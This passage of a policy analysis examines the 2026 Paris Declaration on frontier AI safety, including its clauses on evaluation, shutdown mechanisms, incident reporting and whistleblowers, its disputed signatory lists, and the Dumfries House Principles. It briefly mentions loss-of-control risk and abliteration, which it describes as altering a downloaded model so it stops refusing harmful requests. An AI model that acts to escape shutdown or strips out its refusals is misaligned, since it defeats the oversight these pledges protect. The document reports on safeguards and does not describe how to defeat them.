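| Disclose capabilities, limitations and risks | Developers | Only "known" risks |
| Support evaluation by independent experts | Developers | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate" |
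| Install mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | Only operations "within their control" |
| Agree on types of incident and share information about them | All signatories | They "recognize the value" |
| Offer whistleblowers a confidential channel | Governments | For concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

The common framework is to cover loss of control and deliberate misuse, including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would use shared technical standards and test methods, and the signatories expect the network of government testing institutes to help make results comparable. The repository could hold benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, points out that a standard format would make it easier to see the basis for the cryptic warnings companies give about their own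 models.

The text sets no deadline for creating the repository and names no organisation to run it. Each developer would presumably decide which of its findings are sensitive. A company that found its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have good reason to keep the details secret, but it could also label an embarrassing score "sensitive" to hide it. Signatories could reduce this problem by listing every test they ran, even where they withheld the result.

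The promise of "strict compliance", which sounds like the firmest in the document, depends on whether national authorities have already set standards. In the EU, the AI Act supplies standards of a kind. Schwab and colleagues found no legal duty to evaluate models in the other jurisdictions they reviewed, so a developer in most of those countries would have little to comply with. Governments could change this by adopting their own standards or recognising someone else's. Recognition would suit a small state that lacks the staff to write its own.

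The clause on independent evaluation has the most qualifications. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives an evaluator of its choice a few days' access could keep the promise without changing anything. These qualifications are hard to reconcile with the clause on compliance, in which the same companies accept "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without them. A developer that wants to refuse an evaluator will naturally quote the weaker clause.

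OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI have already accepted more than the Paris text requires by signing the EU's code of practice, which makes outside evaluation the default for the most powerful models. The Paris text is also softer than the September call, in which Finland and Norway had asked for mandatory testing before release. Both countries then signed the Paris text, which requires neither outside evaluation nor testing before release. They may have accepted the weaker wording so that OpenAI and Anthropic would sign it with them.

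Developers made a firmer promise to have mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". That covers the stage at which the summer's break-ins happened, which the AI Act may not cover. The promise applies only to operations within the developers' control, which is reasonable, since Mistral cannot switch off a copy of an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. But the text's examples include "restrictions" and "pauses" as well as shutdowns, so a company might count a much milder measure as meeting the promise. The developers only "acknowledge" the related danger of abliteration, which means altering a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and promise no particular action against it.

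Developers also recognised the importance of reporting lines that protect their internal researchers. OpenAI signed the pledge about a month after dismissing three safety researchers, and this clause would not help an outsider judge whether the company had treated them fairly.

The clause on incidents is the weakest of the main commitments, even though the signatories call rapid alert systems "essential". They see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents, in sharing "timely information" about serious ones, and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Unlike the Illinois law, the Paris declaration sets no deadline, so another delay like OpenAI's in telling Australia about the Medicare breach would be hard to call a violation.

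Governments made one clear promise of their own, which was to offer whistleblowers a secure channel for raising concerns without fear of retaliation. Anyone can check whether Norway or Canada has opened such a channel by a given date, such as the summer of 2027. The channel would be of limited help to the employees who know most about frontier models, because many of them work in California, and Norwegian officials who heard an OpenAI engineer's concerns could not protect the engineer's job.

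### Which governments signed

The Dutch government's list, published on 10 November, names nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It seems to be wrong about at least one of them and perhaps three. El Balad reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the same day that Japan had decided not to sign. Canada's list has six states and leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

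Al Bayan lists the participants and the signatories separately. The leaders of eight countries joined Macron on the call, and with France they make up exactly the nine states on the Dutch list, so the ministry appears to have counted everyone who attended. Six is therefore the safer count of signatories. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes what Andy Burnham told the meeting about cancer treatment, AI risks and the G20, but does not mention a signature.

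The lists of companies differ less. The Dutch list has Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada's adds Sakana AI, a Japanese developer whose government declined to sign. Canada also lists four civil society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri. The declaration remains open for signature, but no one else appears to have signed by early December 2026.

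The groups of countries in this declaration and two others from that autumn overlap little. The San Francisco Declaration is the American-led agreement on protecting AI technology and supply chains, and its list of countries here comes from IANS's *India and Australia Join US-Led Pact to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

| Government | September call (by 22 September) | Paris Declaration (9 November) | San Francisco Declaration (15 November) |
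|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finland | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bahrain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | On the Dutch list, but says it did not sign | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | On the Dutch list only | Yes |
| United States | No | No | Yes |

If Canada's list is right, no government had signed both November declarations by the middle of the month. However, the Netherlands signed in Paris and was expected to sign the American text a week later, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. The two texts deal with different subjects, so a country could support both without contradicting itself. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence of rival camps around France and the United States.

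Japan is the only government in the table to have explained why it did not join the Paris text. Kihara said the government was still considering its response in light of international discussions and should not yet commit to a particular approach, according to ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Jiji Press reports that France had told Japan about the meeting only in the second half of the previous week. That left little time to consult ministries, though Kihara did not give this as the reason.

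Britain refused to sign a different Paris statement in February 2025, saying it lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, according to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Britain has given no such explanation for its absence from the 2026 list, and the new text is much more specific about security. Singapore and the Emirates have not given reasons either. Neither country's leader was on the call, so their absence may not be a refusal.

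BetaKit points out that the United States, China, Google and Meta are absent, and these gaps are more serious. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the call but did not sign. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump had told the UN in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. No EU representative was on the call, although the Commission has more power over frontier developers than all six signatory governments have outside the EU's own rules.

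### A pledge with a private author

Google and other companies accepted another set of promises less than a month later. The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, come from the Ditchley Foundation, a charity founded in 1958 to improve relations between the United States and Europe. The work began on 17 September, when King Charles III invited technology executives, officials and civil society figures to Dumfries House in Scotland. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the British AI minister attended, and Buckingham Palace confirmed that China was represented but did not say by whom, according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026).

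Ditchley coordinated the drafting, and representatives of governments, universities and civil society contributed. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) lists all ten principles, which range from sharing AI's benefits fairly to improving education for disadvantaged people. Two bear directly on frontier safety. One is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, so capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm should undergo rigorous testing. The other is that humans must be responsible for fundamental decisions, such as whether to kill someone, convict them or deny them medical care.

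The drafters said they did not intend to prescribe a system of regulation. The principle on testing does not specify who should run the tests, when, or what should happen if a model fails. Almost any developer could accept that, and it is unclear how formally the companies did. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says the companies "agreed" the principles. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, an Associated Press report, describes representatives of several of them only as "on hand" when Ditchley published the text.

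A private convenor can bring together people who would not join a government's list. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that an invitation to Buckingham Palace had a certain cachet, and that it helped that Britain was not competing with the United States and China for leadership in AI. A smaller hub state could use the same method, because Ditchley needed a respected host and competent drafters rather than a large market. But a charity has no inspectors and cannot pass laws. The principles might matter more as a starting point for Burnham, who attended the launch. He wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and could ask the companies to support firmer versions of what they have already accepted.

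### Whether the joint signature adds anything

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Declaration, but that it had no means of enforcement and "no people to do the follow-ups". He added that Prime Minister Mark Carney did not seem to like regulators. The French AI safety group CeSIA also criticised the lack of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

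The experience after Bletchley partly supports them. Three of the four developers did not hand over their models on time even though a government had signed, but repeated requests from a government institute seem to have helped eventually. The six Paris governments have not said which of their officials will ask OpenAI about its shutdown mechanisms, or when.

Some of them also have a reason not to press too hard. Shortly before the declaration, Carney announced that Canada would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, one of the companies that signed. His government is putting another $150 million into Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, and Bengio's organisation, LawZero, also signed. Canada is therefore funding both a developer it may need to criticise and a group that might otherwise criticise Canada for not doing so. Both may still speak up, but the funding is a good reason to give the follow-up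 to someone else.

The joint signature adds promises that a company cannot make alone, above all the whistleblower channels and clearer laws on who pays when a model causes damage across a border. It adds little to the promises companies made about their own conduct, since OpenAI, for example, could have published the shutdown clause on its website with the same legal effect.

The better argument for these pledges is that they can make later laws easier to pass. The clearest example is the safety framework, which companies promised at Seoul in 2024 and which California, Illinois and the EU's code now expect of large developers. Legislators might have reached the same rule without Seoul, but by then it was hard for companies to call a framework impractical, because a dozen of them had written one. The shutdown clause could have a similar effect, since a developer that has promised to be able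 to stop a model during training will find it awkward to argue that a law requiring this is impossible to obey. The White House commitments of 2023 and the Accord of 2026 both allow for later laws on the same subjects.

A government can also use a pledge to put off legislation. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Australia took part in the Seoul summit and now plans to legislate in 2027, after California and Illinois, which did not take part, had already written the safety framework into law.
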